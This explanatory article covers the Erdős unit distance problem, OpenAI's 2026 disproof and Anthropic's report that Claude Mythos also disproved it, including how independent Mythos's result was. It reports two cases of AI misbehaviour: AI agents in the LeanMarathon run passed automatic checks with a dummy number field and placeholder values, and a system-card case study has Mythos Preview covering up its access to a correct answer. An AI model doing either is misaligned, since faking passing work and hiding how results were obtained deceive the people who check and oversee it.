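# Claude Mythos and the Erdős unit distance problem

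## The unit distance problem and the number theory behind it

The unit distance problem, a question in discrete geometry, is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed it in his 1946 paper *On sets of distances of n points* and guessed that the answer grows only slightly faster than n. Most people working on the problem agreed for the next eighty years. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal AI models had disproved this guess. Within days, staff at its rival Anthropic wrote that their model Claude Mythos could also disprove it.

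By then the problem was famous. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) quotes a standard handbook that calls it "possibly the best known (and simplest to explain) problem in combinatorial geometry". On the website he edits, which catalogues Erdős's problems, Thomas Bloom writes that Erdős offered $300 for a solution in 1982 and by 1995 had raised the prize to $500 for a proof or a disproof.

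The unit distance problem is about how fast u(n) grows as n increases, where u(n) is the largest number of pairs at distance exactly 1 among any n points in the plane. Three points can form an equilateral triangle with side 1, so u(3) = 3. Four points cannot all be one unit from each other, but two such triangles that share a side give u(4) = 5. Exact values soon become hard to find.

### What a square grid can do

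If n points are spaced one unit apart on a line, n − 1 pairs are at distance 1. A square grid with √n points on each side and spacing 1 has about twice as many, 2n − 2√n, and a triangular grid has close to 3n. One unit is the smallest distance in all three arrangements. Erdős showed in the 1946 paper that the smallest distance in a set of n points can occur at most 3n − 6 times, essentially because no more than six points fit around a given point at that distance. The largest distance can occur at most n times. A set with more than a fixed multiple of n unit-distance pairs must therefore have some points closer together than one unit and others farther apart.

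Erdős kept the square grid but chose a different distance in it. He could do this because dividing every coordinate by r turns each distance of r into a distance of 1. So the task is to find a distance that occurs very often among points with whole-number coordinates.

Take r = √1105. Two grid points lie at this distance when their horizontal and vertical separations a and b satisfy a² + b² = 1105, and that equation has many solutions:

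1105 = 4² + 33² = 9² + 32² = 12² + 31² = 23² + 24².

Each of these four sums gives eight separations (a, b), since either number can come first and each can be positive or negative. A grid point far enough from the edge therefore has 32 neighbours at distance √1105. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points has exactly 15,333,376 pairs at that distance, compared with 1,998,000 pairs at distance 1. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √1105, about 33.2, puts those 15 million pairs one unit apart.

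The number 1105 is the product 5 · 13 · 17, and its factors account for the 32. Think of the grid point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi, where i² = −1. Numbers of this form with whole a and b are the Gaussian integers, and a² + b² is the product of a + bi and its mirror image a − bi. Among the Gaussian integers the three primes break up further:

5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i), 17 = (4 + i)(4 − i).

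Multiplying one factor from each pair gives 2 · 2 · 2 = 8 products. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i)(4 + i) = 9 + 32i, and replacing the last factor with 4 − i gives 23 + 24i. Each product can also be multiplied by 1, i, −1 or −i without changing its length, which makes 32 in total.

Every prime that leaves remainder 1 on division by 4 breaks up in this way, so a product m of k different primes of this kind is a sum of two squares in 4 · 2^k ways. Each extra prime doubles the number of neighbours but also increases m, and the distance √m must stay small compared with the grid. *A proof of Erdős's lower bound for unit distances* shows that if the grid has side L and m is at most L²/100, no separation exceeds L/10 in either direction, so each of the 4 · 2^k separations fits into the grid in at least (9L/10)² positions. At most 19 percent of the pairs are therefore lost at the edge.

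What remains is to see how many primes fit. The product of the first k primes of the right kind is roughly e^(k log k), with log the natural logarithm. Keeping this below n allows k to be about log n / log log n. The number of neighbours is then of the order of

2^k = e^(k log 2) = n^(log 2 / log log n),

and the number of pairs is at least n^(1 + c/log log n) for a positive constant c. In *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), a post on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao notes that c can come as close as one likes to log 2, about 0.69.

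Because log log n grows extremely slowly, the extra term in the exponent shrinks slowly, from about 0.13 at n = 10^100 to about 0.09 at n = 10^1000. It still tends to 0, so the number of neighbours per point eventually exceeds any fixed power of log n but falls below any fixed power of n, even n^0.001. A cleverer choice of m does not help, because no whole number up to n is a sum of two squares in more than n^(C/log log n) ways, for a fixed C. *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent*, the 13-page proof on Anthropic's site (the norm-one proof from here on), starts from this limit and looks for a richer supply than the Gaussian integers provide.

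### Bounds from above

Erdős also proved that u(n) is at most a constant times n^(3/2). Two different circles of radius 1 meet in at most two points, so any two points in the set have at most two common neighbours, meaning points at distance 1 from both. Suppose each point has about D neighbours. Each point is then a common neighbour of about D²/2 pairs, for a total of about nD²/2. There are about n²/2 pairs of points, each with at most two common neighbours, so this total is at most about n². Therefore D is at most about √(2n), and the number of unit distances, nD/2, is at most of order n^(3/2).

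Improving on this took decades. In *On Some Problems of Elementary and Combinatorial Geometry* (1975), Erdős reported that Józsa and Szemerédi had just shown, by a complicated argument, that u(n) grows strictly more slowly than n^(3/2). Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter lowered the exponent to 4/3 in 1984. Sheffer gives a short proof in *Polynomial Methods and Incidence Theory*, modelled on a later argument of Székely's. It starts with a unit circle around each of the n points, so that two points at distance 1 lie on each other's circles. The points are the nodes of a network, and the arcs between consecutive points on a circle are its links. Any drawing of a network with v nodes and e links, where e is at least 4v, has at least a constant times e³/v² crossings. But n circles cross at most n(n − 1) times, so e³/n² is at most a constant times n². Hence e, and therefore u(n), is at most a constant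 times n^(4/3). Work since 1984 has lowered only the constant, as Morrison notes in *Spencer-Szemerédi-Trotter unit-distance upper bound*.

The exponent 4/3 is hard to beat because the crossing argument also works for parabolas, and there 4/3 can't be improved. Tao replaces the unit circle with a parabola and counts pairs of points whose separation has the form (t, t²). A rectangular piece of the ordinary grid, about n^(1/3) wide and n^(2/3) high, has on the order of n^(4/3) such pairs. A better bound for circles would therefore have to use some property that circles have and parabolas lack.

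Results for other ways of measuring distance made Erdős's conjecture look more plausible. Sheffer reports that Matoušek showed in 2011 that for most of them the maximum number of unit distances among n points is at most of order n log n log log n, far below n^(4/3). Alon, Bucić and Sauermann sharpened this in 2025, and Morrison cites their result in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false* as part of the reason people kept believing Erdős. It was weak evidence for the ordinary distance, because Erdős's grid already has more unit distances than those bounds allow.

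### Two forms of the conjecture

Erdős stated his conjecture in a weaker and a stronger form. In 1946 he wrote only that u(n) seemed likely to be less than n^(1+ε), where ε is an arbitrarily small positive number. In 1975 he went further and expected that the lower bound, n^(1 + c/log log n), "gives the right order of magnitude". Mathematicians have used both versions since.

The stronger version, the uniform-constant form, is that there is a fixed constant C such that u(n) ≤ n^(1 + C/log log n) for all large n. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 90*, an entry in a collection of conjectures written for the proof checker Lean, has this form. Pach, Raz and Solymosi, in *Erdős's Unit Distance Problem and Rigidity*, likewise describe Erdős's lower bound as conjecturally optimal. The weaker version, the o(1) form, is that u(n) ≤ n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that tends to 0 as n grows. Equivalently,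 for every ε > 0, u(n) ≤ n^(1+ε) for all large enough n. The web page *Erdős unit distance exponent*, which tracks the best known bounds, states the conjecture in this weaker form.

Since C/log log n tends to 0, the first form implies the second. The converse fails, so the two forms have different conditions for refutation. Refuting the o(1) form requires a fixed ε > 0 and infinitely many n with u(n) ≥ n^(1+ε). Refuting the uniform-constant form requires only that, for every constant C, u(n) exceeds n^(1+C/log log n) for arbitrarily large n. This can happen even if the exponent tends to 1, as long as its excess over 1 shrinks more slowly than 1/log log n.

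Suppose someone found sets of n points with n^(1 + 1/√(log log n)) unit distances, for infinitely many n. The extra term 1/√(log log n) is larger than C/log log n once √(log log n) exceeds C, which eventually happens for any C, so the uniform-constant form would be false. The example would not contradict the o(1) form, because 1/√(log log n) tends to 0. For C = 10, the crossover comes when n has about 10^43 digits, so no computer experiment with actual points could tell the two forms apart. The norm-one proof similarly has a gain in the exponent that tends to 0, while OpenAI's proof gains a fixed power of n and so refutes both forms.

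### Number fields and their integers

The 2026 constructions replace the Gaussian integers with larger number systems. A number field consists of all the numbers that arithmetic can produce from the rational numbers and finitely many algebraic numbers, which are roots of polynomials with integer coefficients. The field Q(i) consists of all a + bi with a and b rational, and Q(√2) of all a + b√2. Both have degree 2 because each element has two rational coordinates. Elements of Q(i, √3) have the form a + bi + c√3 + di√3, so its degree is 4. Adding the square root of another prime doubles the degree, so i and the square roots of nine different primes give a field of degree 1,024.

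Each field contains algebraic integers, the elements that are roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients and leading coefficient 1. For example, √2 is an algebraic integer because it is a root of x² − 2. So is (1 + √5)/2, despite its denominator, because it is a root of x² − x − 1, but 1/2 is not an algebraic integer. Sums and products of algebraic integers are also algebraic integers, and the algebraic integers of Q(i) are exactly the Gaussian integers.

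An embedding maps a field into the complex numbers while preserving addition and multiplication. The field Q(√2) has two embeddings. One takes a + b√2 to itself, and the other takes it to a − b√2, which preserves sums and products because √2 and −√2 satisfy the same equation. A field of degree d always has d embeddings. An embedding is real if all its values are real numbers, and the others are complex and come in conjugate pairs. The fourth root of 2 generates a field of degree 4 with two real embeddings and one complex pair, because x⁴ = 2 has the solutions ±1.189 and ±1.189i. The norm-one proof needs fields with both real and complex embeddings.

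The norm of a number is the product of its d images. The norm of a + b√2 is a² − 2b² and that of a + bi is a² + b², so Erdős's trick amounts to finding many Gaussian integers of norm 1105. The norm of a nonzero algebraic integer is a nonzero whole number, so its d images cannot all have absolute value less than 1. Much of the argument below relies on this fact.

The norm also has a relative version. If K is a field without i, and a and b belong to K, then the relative norm of a + bi over K is a² + b². When K consists of real numbers and this norm equals 1, (a, b) is a unit vector in the plane. The simplest interesting example, with K the rationals, is (2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5, which gives the vector (3/5, 4/5).

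A unit is an algebraic integer whose reciprocal is also an algebraic integer, so its norm is 1 or −1. The Gaussian integers have four units: 1, −1, i and −i. In Q(√2), the number 1 + √2 is a unit with reciprocal √2 − 1. Its powers are also units, so there are infinitely many. By Dirichlet's unit theorem, a field with r real embeddings and s pairs of complex embeddings has r + s − 1 independent units, and every unit is a root of unity times a product of integer powers of these. The number of independent units is 0 for Q(i), 1 for Q(√2) and 2 for the field generated by the fourth root of 2.

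### A lattice in d dimensions and its shadow in the plane

Erdős used the Gaussian integers inside a square. This method does not carry over directly to most other number fields. In Q(√2), for example, the powers of √2 − 1, which is about 0.414, are all integers of the field, and they shrink towards 0. Every interval of the number line therefore contains infinitely many integers of Q(√2), so the set of all integers of size at most 10 is infinite.

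The remedy is to use all the embeddings together as coordinates, so that a + b√2 goes to the point (a + b√2, a − b√2). Then √2 − 1 goes to (0.414, −2.414) and its square to (0.172, 5.828). One coordinate can shrink only if the other grows, because their product is a nonzero whole number. The points now stay at least a fixed distance apart and form a lattice, a regular array in which the surroundings of every point look the same. There are 143 points with both coordinates between −10 and 10.

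In general, a field of degree d gives each of its elements d real coordinates, one from each real embedding and two from each complex pair, and its integers form a lattice in d-dimensional space. Dubickas, Sha and Shparlinski (2017), in *On distances in lattices from algebraic number fields*, call this construction classical. The density of the lattice depends on the discriminant of the field, which is the squared determinant of a square table listing all the embeddings of each element in a basis for the integers. For Q(√2), with basis 1 and √2, the rows are (1, √2) and (1, −√2), the determinant is −2√2 and the discriminant is 8. Each cell of the lattice has area √8, about 2.83, so a square of side 20 should hold about 400/2.83 ≈ 141 points, close to the true 143.

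To compare fields of different degree, mathematicians use the root discriminant, which is the d-th root of the absolute discriminant for a field of degree d. It is 2 for Q(i) and 2.83 for Q(√2). Adjoining square roots of primes one after another increases it. Q(√5) has root discriminant 2.2, Q(√5, √13) has 8.1, and Q(√5, √13, √17) has 33.2, which is again √1105.

To get points in the plane from the lattice, the construction keeps the finite set of lattice points whose coordinates in all embeddings are at most some bound R, then discards every embedding except one. A complex embedding gives points in the plane directly, while a real one gives them through pairs (x, y) of field integers. Different field integers have different images, so no two points coincide. From degree 3 upwards, as Alon and colleagues point out, the full set of integers no longer forms a lattice when projected into the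 plane. The projection of the finite set can be very crowded, with points much closer together than one unit. Erdős's problem allows this, and the limit of 3n − 6 on how often the smallest distance can occur shows that some crowding is necessary.

The unit distances come from translating lattice points. Suppose that the lattice, rescaled if necessary, contains a set U of vectors of length 1 in every complex coordinate. Adding such a vector to a point in the window of radius R − 1 gives a point in the window of radius R, and in the shadow the two lie one unit apart. The number of unit distances is therefore at least half the size of U times the number of points in the smaller window. When R = 10, the smaller window has 81 percent of the larger one's area in each complex coordinate, and so 0.81^f of its volume over f coordinates. Losses like this, exponential in the degree, occur in all the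 constructions, and U has to be large enough to outweigh them.

### Ideals, class groups and towers

In Erdős's grid a large U came from splitting primes. Larger fields split primes too, with a complication: factorisation into numbers need not be unique. Among the integers a + b√−5 one has

6 = 2 · 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5),

and none of the four factors breaks up further. Number theorists restore unique factorisation by working with ideals. An ideal is a set of integers of the field that is closed under addition and under multiplication by any integer of the field. All multiples of one fixed number form an ideal, but some ideals are not of this type. The combinations of 2 and 1 + √−5 are an example: no single number generates them. Every nonzero ideal is a product of prime ideals in exactly one way.

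The class group sorts ideals by how they fail to come from numbers. Two ideals belong to the same class when multiplying one by some number in the field gives the other, and the class number h is the number of classes. It is 1 for Q(i) and 2 for Q(√−5). In the unit distance problem, choosing one prime ideal from each of k mirror-image pairs and multiplying the choices together gives 2^k ideals. By the pigeonhole principle, some class contains at least 2^k/h of them, and the ratio of any two ideals in that class comes from a number in the field. To estimate the loss from dividing by h, Alon and colleagues use the fact that h is at most the absolute discriminant for fields of degree 4 or more.

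Tao's rough calculation suggests that moving to a bigger field doesn't improve on Erdős's exponent if the degree stays fixed. Take t primes, all of size about T, in a field of degree D, and suppose each splits into D prime ideals. These ideals form Dt/2 mirror-image pairs, which yield about 2^(Dt/2) numbers of equal length, while the point set has about T^(Dt/2) points. The number of unit distances is then around n^(1 + log 2/log T), where n is the number of points. If D is fixed, n can grow only through t. Since t different primes cannot all be small, T has to grow roughly like log n, which gives Erdős's exponent again. Will Sawin, one of Alon's co-authors, reaches the same conclusion from the distribution of prime ideals. He thinks this probably made the better construction harder to find, because someone trying one fixed field after another would see no sign that the choice of field matters.

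The exponent improves if the degree grows while the primes stay comparatively small. The discriminant then becomes the obstacle, because as it grows the lattice becomes sparser and the bound on the class number grows like the root discriminant to the power d. The construction therefore needs fields of very high degree whose root discriminant stays small. Adjoining more square roots is an easy way to raise the degree, but it also raises the root discriminant, which reached 33.2 in the earlier example.

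In a class field tower, the root discriminant is the same at every level. A prime ramifies in a larger field when a prime ideal appears more than once in its factorisation, as 2 does in the Gaussian integers, where 2 = −i(1 + i)². An extension is unramified if no prime ideal of the smaller field ramifies in it (a further condition concerns the real embeddings), and it then has the same root discriminant as the smaller field. For example, adding i to Q(√−5) changes the discriminant from −20 to 400 and the degree from 2 to 4, but the root discriminant remains 4.47. Every number field has a largest unramified extension whose symmetries commute, called its Hilbert class field, and the degree of this extension equals the class number of the original field. Taking the Hilbert class field of each new field in turn produces the tower.

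For Q(√−5) the tower ends after one step, because the new field has class number 1. Golod and Shafarevich proved in 1964 that some other towers never end. The norm-one proof uses one of these, the tower over the field generated by the square root of 111,546,435, which is the product of the eight primes from 3 to 23. It uses only the steps whose degree is a power of 2, and there are infinitely many of these. The root discriminant is large, about 21,000, but it is the same in every field of the tower.

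## What Anthropic's staff announced in May 2026

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's conjecture. The company described the system as a new general-purpose reasoning model, not trained specifically for mathematics or equipped to search through proof strategies. OpenAI's researchers were testing it on a collection of Erdős problems when it produced the proof in a single attempt. People then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to work on the exposition. Outside mathematicians checked the argument and wrote a companion paper.

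OpenAI wrote that this was the first time AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a subfield of mathematics. In comments OpenAI published, Noga Alon of Princeton, who had heard Erdős mention the problem in many lectures, called the solution "an outstanding achievement", and the Fields medallist Tim Gowers called it "a milestone in AI mathematics". A rival laboratory therefore had reason to test whether its own model could solve the problem too.

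The model's proof gains a fixed power of n but does not give its value. In *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), Will Sawin of Princeton showed that u(n) is at least about n^1.014 for infinitely many n. He obtained the number fields for this bound from a criterion of Golod and Shafarevich. Sawin submitted the paper before the public knew that the conjecture was false. The preprint server logged it at 00:37 UTC on 20 May, when it was still the evening of 19 May in the United States, and OpenAI called the refinement "forthcoming" in its post dated 20 May.

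Anthropic's staff ran Claude Mythos on the problem over the following weekend, 23–24 May. By then OpenAI's proof, the companion paper and an abridged version of the OpenAI model's chain of thought had been online for three days. Levent Alpöge and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic posted about the runs on X on 26 May.

### The two posts

Alpöge is a number theorist, and so has the right training to judge proofs that take nearly all their ideas from algebraic number theory. Alpöge's post reported a check of whether Mythos could also solve the problem, and how, and found that it could. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly survey of AI news, attributed the check to curiosity and wrote in *AI 170 Lack of Executive Order* (2026) that Mythos sometimes arrived at OpenAI's argument and sometimes at a different one. According to the main press report, The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's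 landmark Erdős problem*, it "frequently" took a different route. Neither account gives a count, so "sometimes" and "frequently" could describe the same results.

Alpöge has kept working with the model since. Willison (2026) quotes on his weblog a note from November 2026 in which Alpöge describes formalising some later arguments with Claude and adds that "this time Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge knows the mathematics and is also very enthusiastic about the tool, and both facts matter when the only account of an experiment comes from the people who ran it.

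Douglas, an engineer at Anthropic, credited OpenAI in his post with disproving the conjecture first and compared the achievement to the four-minute mile. Roger Bannister ran the first mile in under four minutes in May 1954, and John Landy ran a faster one 46 days later. People usually tell the story to show that a barrier becomes easier to pass once somebody has passed it. On that reading, Douglas was being generous to OpenAI and also conceding that Mythos had an advantage, since Anthropic's staff knew before they started that the conjecture was false.

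He then called Mythos's proof "cute" and "simple" and concluded that there is a "serious overhang in discoveries", meaning a stock of results that existing models could already produce but that nobody has yet asked them for. Douglas's claim covers all the problems on which nobody has tried the models, and a single success on a problem that another model had just solved can support it only indirectly. Alpöge's claim concerns one problem, and a reader can test part of it by checking a proof.

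### Which Mythos it was

Hardly anyone outside Anthropic could use Claude Mythos in May 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, introduced Claude Mythos Preview and described it as the company's most capable language model to date. Anthropic said it would not offer the model to the general public, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Instead, the company gave access to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity use only. This was the first time Anthropic had published a system card for a model without putting the model on general sale.

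Mowshowitz noted in the same post that by late May the partners in this programme, Project Glasswing, had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access to the model. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* discusses this request.

Anthropic's employees had been using an early version of Claude Mythos since 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it was safe to deploy on internal systems. They could easily try it on a geometry problem over a weekend. Outsiders could not repeat the experiment, and even the partners' terms of access did not cover mathematics.

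The model in the posts was most likely Mythos Preview, the only Mythos model that Anthropic had announced by then, but no published account confirms it. On 4 June, the X user leo (2026) reported that red teamers, who test models for dangerous behaviour, had received a newer version codenamed Oceanus the day before. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, the same day Willison (2026) published *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public heard of it, so they may well have had some form of its successor on 23 May, two and a half weeks before the release.

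The version affects whether the training data could have included OpenAI's proof, which was published on 20 May. Anthropic had finished Mythos Preview by 7 April, so its data cannot have contained the proof. This is harder to rule out for a model still in training in late May, although three days would have been very little time to add it. The version also affects the overhang claim, because a discovery that a model could have made since February is better evidence of a backlog than one that needed a newly trained model.

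### What Anthropic released and what it kept back

Anthropic put one document on its website, the 13-page norm-one proof. Mythos found the argument, but Claude Opus 4.7, another of the company's models, prepared this version, The Decoder reports. Readers cannot tell from the document how much Opus 4.7 changed, filled in or tidied. The file names no author and does not mention Mythos.

Thirteen pages may seem long for something cute and simple. The description makes more sense in view of what goes into the argument. *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent* relies on four substantial theorems from outside, all of them established: one by van der Corput from 1936, the tower criterion of Golod and Shafarevich, and bounds by Zimmert and Louboutin from 1981 and 2001. Much of the rest is bookkeeping that a patient graduate student in number theory could follow. (Alpöge's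 one-page proof, which Tao credits to Mythos, is a separate document and fits the description better.)

Oddly, OpenAI's result appears nowhere in the file. The concluding remarks even leave open whether the true size of u(n) is

n^(1 + c · log log log n / log log n)

up to the value of c, which is the kind of growth that the proof establishes from below. OpenAI's much larger gain had already settled this question. Anyone who came across the file without its context would take it for the first disproof of the conjecture. The omission is what one would expect if Mythos worked without sight of the news, but it could equally come from the instructions that Opus 4.7 received for the write-up, and Anthropic has not released those.

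The omission also makes it easy to miss that the two companies stated Erdős's conjecture differently. OpenAI used the o(1) form, while Anthropic's norm-one proof uses the uniform-constant form. "Mythos solves it too" is therefore accurate for the published proof if the problem is the uniform-constant form. For the o(1) form, readers have to rely on the report that other runs arrived at OpenAI's argument, because Anthropic's PDF contains nothing from those runs.

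Anthropic also did not publish the prompts, the harness, the number of runs, the share of them that succeeded or the cost. The proof's correctness does not depend on these details, but without them outsiders cannot tell whether Mythos solves the problem on most attempts or once in a thousand. After checking the first proof, OpenAI's researchers measured how often their models solved the problem with different amounts of computing time and published the results, though they did not name the model that found the proof.

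### First reactions and some errors

The posts got little attention compared with OpenAI's announcement. The Decoder ran a short item with "reportedly" in the headline and quoted the mathematician Daniel Litt, who judged the Mythos result "a bit worse" than OpenAI's. It compared the result with Google DeepMind's report, around the same time, that an AI-assisted system had solved nine Erdős problems. The Decoder considered that system less impressive to a purist who wants a language model to do everything unaided, because it relies on Lean. It noted that the Mythos runs didn't use a language model alone either, since they went through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

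Mowshowitz covered the Mythos result in two sentences. The same post noted a caution from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that solving Erdős problems is not "true invention". Mowshowitz complained that the world was basically ignoring the month's results on these problems.

Some of the accounts that did appear contain mistakes, most commonly about the problem's number. Tokenfeed's *Claude Mythos finds a cute simple proof* calls the unit distance problem "Erdős conjecture #1196", but it is number 90 in Bloom's catalogue. Number 1196 is a different problem, which AI had solved earlier. Its only connection to this story is that Anthropic's staff built their test system after that solution, and whoever summarized the news evidently confused the two problems.

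The same item reports that the AI called its own solution cute, but that was Douglas's word. It also likens Mythos's discovery of OpenAI's solution to noticing "a slower route on the map", which is backwards because OpenAI's argument gives the stronger theorem. Some other accounts wrongly described Douglas as head of alignment science at Anthropic.

Douglas himself introduced one error. In crediting OpenAI he wrote "5.5", as though the disproof had come from GPT-5.5. That model was already in public use, and Mowshowitz's post that week mentions a lawyer who had come round to using GPT-5.5 Pro for legal work. OpenAI described its model only as internal and new. The error makes the overhang look larger than the evidence supports. If GPT-5.5 had found the proof, anyone with access to it might have made the discovery by asking the right question. But OpenAI's model was unreleased and Anthropic's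 was restricted, so only a small number of people could have asked.

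## How Mythos was run and how independent its result is

The few people at Anthropic who could put the question to Mythos used a harness, which is software that starts several copies of a model, gives each one the problem and passes results between them. The harness runs on Claude Code, a coding agent that lets a model write files, run programs and work for hours without waiting for a person to reply.

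### The harness step by step

The Decoder describes the procedure in one sentence, and statements by Anthropic's staff add a few details. Several instances of Claude Code, each with access to Mythos, receive the problem and develop their own approaches without seeing what the others write. One instance then summarises the results. The harness gives this summary to further instances as a starting point, and they again work independently. Claude also referees the output, and the process continues until something passes.

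Anthropic's staff built the harness after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved problem 1196 in Bloom's catalogue in an autonomous run earlier in 2026. That problem, posed by Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi in 1966, concerns sets of large whole numbers in which no member divides another. So the harness was not made for the unit distance problem, which belongs to a different part of mathematics. It probably existed before OpenAI's announcement, since the Mythos runs came only three days later.

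Isolation in the first round keeps the attempts different. The summary saves later instances from repeating dead ends, but it also makes them more alike because they have all read the same text. Agreement among second-round instances is therefore weak evidence that their strategy is right. In *Stellar Colosseum*, Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) describe a more elaborate harness from Google Research and warn of a similar effect, where many candidates are variants of one idea and a rarer idea can disappear before any instance has explored it properly.

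A harness can greatly improve a model's results. Lin and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 300 theorem-proving tasks from theoretical computer science. According to an automated grader, the model proved 30.3 percent of them on its own and 54.0 percent inside the harness. A success inside a harness is therefore weaker evidence of what the model can do alone than a success in a single attempt.

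The referee is the weak point of Anthropic's design because it is also Claude, and a model may miss gaps in another instance's draft that it would leave in its own. Lin and colleagues found some sign of this when they chose between two candidate proofs for each task. The chosen proof was correct in 64.7 percent of cases when they used Gemini 3.1 Pro's own verifier, and in 71.0 percent when they used critiques from a second model, Gemini 3.7 Flash.

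Automated checks can also fail more badly than that. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes an attempt to have an AI harness translate OpenAI's disproof into Lean. Lean's main library of mathematics contains almost none of the number theory that the disproof needs, and the harness did not allow the agents to assume missing results as axioms. The agents instead defined a "number field" as a dummy record and filled in the key step with placeholder values. The code passed every automatic check even though it proved nothing. The run then stayed stuck at the same point round after round, because the next steps, which were geometric, needed actual number fields.

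Alpöge's one-page proof has passed a much stricter check. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* is a complete Lean version of it, with no gaps and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. The final theorem involves only points in the plane, the number of pairs at distance 1 and the bound n^(1 + C/log log n). A dummy number field in the middle of the proof could not have led to that theorem, for the same reason that the other run stalled. The proof's correctness therefore does not depend on Claude's refereeing or on anyone's assurance. The Lean check cannot establish where the proof's ideas came from.

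### One long attempt and many shorter ones

Alpöge later said the runs took a few hours early on a Saturday, which would be 23 May. That limits how many rounds the harness could have gone through, but not how many instances worked in parallel, and Alpöge's account doesn't include that number. For comparison, the largest searches in the Google harness started from slightly over 100 parallel candidates.

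OpenAI's procedure was simpler. Its model worked in a single generation, without ideas from other instances or a summary to start from. OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, an abridged version of the model's reasoning, is 125 pages long.

In the first pages, the model tries several ideas that fail. One is to take d unit vectors in general position and form all their partial sums. This gives 2^d points and about (n log₂ n)/2 unit distances, fewer than Erdős's grid has when n is large. Another is to use the powers of (3 + 4i)/5, which all have length 1, but clearing the denominators leads back to the Gaussian integers. Separate copies of a good arrangement add points without increasing the number of unit distances per point. Replacing each point by a cluster fails because two unit circles meet in at most two points. Between these attempts, the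 model tries to prove the conjecture using the crossing argument, Fourier analysis and the rigidity of frameworks, but finds each too weak.

For Mythos, a finished proof is public, but nothing comparable to OpenAI's document is. That document shows where the model's reasoning was tentative and what it had to discard, though it has been rewritten and may be tidier than the original. OpenAI's run is also a better test of a model by itself, because all the work had to happen in one line of thought. Anthropic's runs tested a model together with software that can restart it, correct it and give it information about what has already failed.

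### Leaks through the weights, the web and the prompt

Anyone can read the proofs, check the Lean code and compare the dates on the two companies' documents. Outsiders have only statements by Anthropic's staff as evidence of how the harness was designed, that internet access was blocked, that the work took a few hours and that some runs reached OpenAI's argument. Anthropic has not disclosed the wording of the prompt or the number of failed runs.

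The model could have learned OpenAI's proof in training only if the proof was in its training data, which Anthropic describes as a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets and text generated by other models. Mythos Preview's training data could not have included the proof, whatever the exact cutoff was, because the system card came out 43 days before OpenAI's announcement. A small doubt remains only if the staff used an early version of the next model.

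Mythos's weights certainly contained a lot of number theory, and the outside theorems in the norm-one proof had all been published decades earlier. Mythos was independent of OpenAI's proof in the way that a well-read mathematician would have been if they knew the tools but had not heard how to combine them.

The web was the more serious danger. Claude Code can normally fetch web pages, and by 23 May a search for the problem's name would have turned up the disproof. Anthropic's staff say they blocked internet access. The agents must still have had some connection, because the model runs on the company's servers, so the block presumably applied to the tools they could use to look things up. It would not have stopped them from reading a copy of OpenAI's PDF on the same machine, if there was one. That worry is plausible with this model, because the system card has a case study of Mythos Preview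 covering up its access to the correct answer in another task.

The published proof is better evidence against a leak than the statement about the internet. A model that had found OpenAI's files would have had a complete proof of a stronger theorem. Mythos instead proved a weaker theorem by a different method, and the write-up leaves open a question that OpenAI's result had settled. A model trying to hide a leak could in principle have done the same, but it would still have had to find a second valid disproof of an eighty-year-old conjecture, which is the achievement in dispute.

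OpenAI's rewritten reasoning, online since 20 May, complicates the question of independence because it touches on the idea behind Mythos's route. On its third page it considers units as a source of unit vectors and estimates that a field with r independent units has about (log L)^r of them up to size L. It adds that "maybe there is an optimization" if the degree of the field grows with n, but drops the idea because the set of points grows too. The same page then looks at relative units of norm 1 in CM fields, such as those formed by adding i to a field with only real embeddings, and abandons that source because it finds only finitely many. The norm-one proof uses relative units in fields that have both real and complex embeddings before i is added. There the number of independent relative units is a quarter of the degree, and the method works by letting the degree grow.

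Mythos probably didn't take the idea of using units from this passage, although the idea was arguably public three days before the runs. The passage would have been a poor hint, because it describes one of dozens of rejected ideas in a long document, and the same company had also released a full solution by other means. It seems much more likely that two models with similar training both thought of units, which any number theorist would try early on, and that Mythos or its harness followed the idea further.

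This reasoning covers only the published route. In other runs, which Anthropic has not released, Mythos reportedly reached OpenAI's own argument. Those runs would look the same whether Mythos had rediscovered the argument or seen it, so the case against a leak rests on the model's age and the block on web access.

The third possible leak is the unpublished prompt. Mythos may have been asked whether the conjecture is true, asked for a counterexample, or even given number fields as a hint, and these would be very different tests. Most mathematicians believed the conjecture, so a model trained on their papers will tend to look for a proof first. A request for a counterexample would let it skip that step.

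The reasoning from OpenAI's model gives a rough idea of how much each hint would help. It starts from the uniform-constant form, as Mythos's published proof does. Several pages cover what a positive and a negative answer would require, and include attempts at both, so a hint about which answer was correct would have saved that model a good part of its early work. Algebraic numbers of higher degree first come up on page 3, and page 6 has the sentence "Number fields deserve a closer look." The reasoning runs to 125 pages, so thinking of number fields was evidently a small part of the job compared with making them work. If Mythos's work was similar, a prompt that mentioned number fields would have helped without giving the proof away. A prompt that mentioned class-field towers would have given away more of the proof, because they are the ingredient that keeps the root discriminant fixed as the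 degree grows.

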